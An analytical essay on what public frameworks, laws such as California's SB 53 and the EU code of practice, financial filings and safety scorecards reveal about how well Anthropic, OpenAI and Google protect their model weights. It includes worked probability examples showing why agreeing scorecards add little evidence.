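OpenAI and Google have made weaker promises about outside review. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it "may" ask independent experts about risks or whether its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI assesses that framework itself each year. If it finds that it isn't following the European code, it will write a plan to correct this, but it doesn't promise to publish the plan. Google involves outsiders "as needed".

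Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers the risk from AI agents inside the companies, however, and a company could do well in that assessment while protecting its model weights poorly against theft.

According to Anthropic, it and the other companies behind the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with outside "auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep that pledge by having evaluators test what its models can do, without letting an auditor examine how it protects the weights.

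### What the laws require on model weights

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the cybersecurity practices that protect their unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or insiders. The law doesn't set a security level, whether RAND's or anyone else's, or require figures for security budgets or staff.

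The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. The code's safety and security chapter is more demanding than the Californian law because signatories must define a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. A draft from March 2025 named RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text contains no RAND level.

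The code also addresses resources more directly than the Californian law does. It calls for a company's management to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power, to the people responsible for managing severe risks. This is a process requirement, like the duty of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. It sets no minimum amount, and a company doesn't have to publish what it allocates.

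OpenAI's published framework serves as both its framework under the Californian law and the public summary of a fuller document under the European code. The public version doesn't name the attackers that OpenAI intends to stop, although the code requires a goal that names them. OpenAI has presumably written such a goal and shown it to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the code. The office may know considerably more about OpenAI's security than the public does.

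#### Why legal duties make frameworks less informative

No law required companies to publish their first frameworks. Suppose that, without a law, 80% of well-resourced companies and 40% of poorly resourced ones would describe how they protect their model weights. A reader who was 50% confident that a company was well resourced would become 67% confident after reading such a description. If a law raised the two rates to 99% and 96%, the same description would raise the reader's confidence to only 51%.

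The European code also affects what a framework contains. The security table in OpenAI's framework has four headings: protection of unreleased weights, hardening of the interfaces to them, insider threats and security assurance. They nearly match those in the code's security appendix. Their presence mainly shows that OpenAI was following the code, though it may also care a great deal about each topic.

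Google's Level 2+ may have a similar origin. Google designed the extra measures to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the two groups that the code names. Both documents also include background checks, sandboxes and checks of training data for tampering. A similar origin would explain why Google raised its recommendation from 2 to 2+ in April 2026 while leaving its reasoning almost unchanged. If so, Level 2+ is weak evidence that Google had decided for itself to spend more on protection against insiders.

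Anthropic addresses legal requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it lists beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. It describes the policy as voluntary, and no law obliges it to recommend SL4 or set itself dated goals. The policy is therefore better evidence of what the company wants than the compliance framework is, though it's also easier to change.

SB 53 makes the individual statements more believable because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than Anthropic's average annual cost per employee, so a company could easily save more than the fine by skipping a control. The larger deterrents are probably the publicity and the risk that an employee reports the company, since the law also protects whistleblowers.

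The public can also learn little from disclosure law about whether a company's security has failed. Under SB 53, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, so a company might not have to report on that ground that a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied its weights. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches more broadly, including theft of weights, but companies report them to the AI Office, not to the public.

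### Security spending in financial filings

Companies have a stronger reason to be accurate in a prospectus than in a safety framework, because investors who lose money can sue over a material error or omission. But a regulator hasn't necessarily checked the text, and the cover of Anthropic's October filing carries the standard notice that no regulatory body has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

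The threat of lawsuits seems to have led to at least one safety disclosure, that Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner found no separate announcement of this in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors apparently learned of it first. A fast change in how Anthropic develops its main product is clearly material to investors. A security budget is much less likely to be material, because it is a small part of the company's costs.

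*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. If quarterly security spending had doubled from $100 million to $200 million, the margin would have fallen by 0.6 percentage points. An analyst couldn't attribute that drop to security, because a small change in the price of computing power would have the same effect.

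The totals for personnel and for compute and infrastructure reported from the prospectus don't list security separately either. The salary of an analyst who reads security alerts would count as personnel spending, while storage for the logs would probably count as infrastructure. Anthropic may not know how much of its cloud bills pays for guarding rented data centres.

The filing makes a lack of money a less plausible explanation for any shortage of security staff. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Even a security team of 10% of its employees would cost about $680 million a year by the earlier estimate, or 0.5% of that cash. If the team is too small, the cause is more likely to be difficulty in hiring or managers' priorities.

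Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic used the prospectus to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has some incentive to do that when addressing investors and an incentive to emphasise its caution in a safety framework, so neither document is a neutral account of its priorities.

#### Alphabet and OpenAI

Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes an audited annual report, but spending on AI model security is even harder to find there. The company has roughly 190,000 employees and spends about $60 billion a year on research and development. Even the high end of the earlier guess for Level 2+ staff costs, $80 million, is only 0.13% of that spending. Alphabet also doesn't report Google DeepMind as a separate business. It groups the development of its general AI models with some shared corporate costs under "Alphabet-level activities".

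US securities rules require annual reports to include a cybersecurity section describing how the company manages material cyber risks, whether it uses outside assessors, and what roles its managers and board play. The rules don't require the company to disclose its security budget or headcount. Anthropic didn't need this section in its prospectus but will presumably have to include one in its first annual report, in early 2027. That report could be the company's first description of its security management under securities law, though it probably won't include much about staffing.

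Listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Theft of a leading model's weights would probably qualify. This rule now applies to Anthropic as well as Alphabet, so a long period without a reported theft will be slightly reassuring about both. The reassurance is limited because a company can report only the thefts it notices, and a poorly staffed security team notices fewer.

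OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a prospectus by early December, so outsiders know about its finances mostly from press reports. Its nonprofit parent files a public tax return, but the return doesn't break down the operating company's costs. The companies disclose different amounts because their legal status differs, which isn't evidence of which one spends most on security. Even if OpenAI published full accounts, its security spending would probably be as hard to isolate as Anthropic's.

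### Scorecards based on the same text

Several organisations grade AI companies on safety. The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts used public information and the companies' answers to a survey. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

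Security is not one of the six graded areas, so the grades do not measure how well a company protects its model weights. The experts had no access to the companies' systems. A company could improve its grade by writing a clearer framework or answering the survey more fully, without hiring anyone. The grades do help readers who have no time to compare long documents, and an expert may notice a gap that most readers would miss.

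The institute is independent of the companies but not neutral. Techkoll reports that on 18 November 2026 the institute published a statement by well-known figures condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The panel sets the grades, but the institute chooses the indicators and the experts.

METR is among the organisations that have published comparisons of companies' safety policies. When two organisations' scorecards agree about the same framework, the second can at most confirm that the first organisation read the framework correctly. The agreement adds no new information about the company itself.

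A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the second grade adds. Suppose 60% of well-resourced companies and 40% of poorly resourced ones have a well-written security section. A grader gives a high mark to 90% of the well-written sections and to 10% of the others. The chance of a high mark is then

well resourced: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

poorly resourced: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

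The likelihood ratio is 0.58 ÷ 0.42, or about 1.38, so one high mark takes a reader from 50% to 58%. If a second grader's errors are unrelated to the first's, the chance of two high marks is

well resourced: 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49

poorly resourced: 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.33

That ratio is about 1.48, which raises the reader's estimate to just under 60%. A reader who treated the two marks as independent evidence about the company would square 1.38 and arrive at an estimate of 66%.

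| High marks from graders of the same text | Correct probability | Probability if the reader treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 60% | 66% |
| 10 | 60% | 96% |

The correct figure can't exceed 60%, however many graders agree, because their agreement can only establish that the section is well written, and a well-written section has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The same limit applies to a reader who has already studied a framework and then looks up its grade.

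Evidence from another source doesn't have this limit. Suppose an authorized tester tries to copy a decoy model out of a company's systems and fails, and that such a failure is three times as likely at a well-resourced company as at a poorly resourced one. A reader who was 60% confident from the text that the company is well resourced would then be 82% confident.
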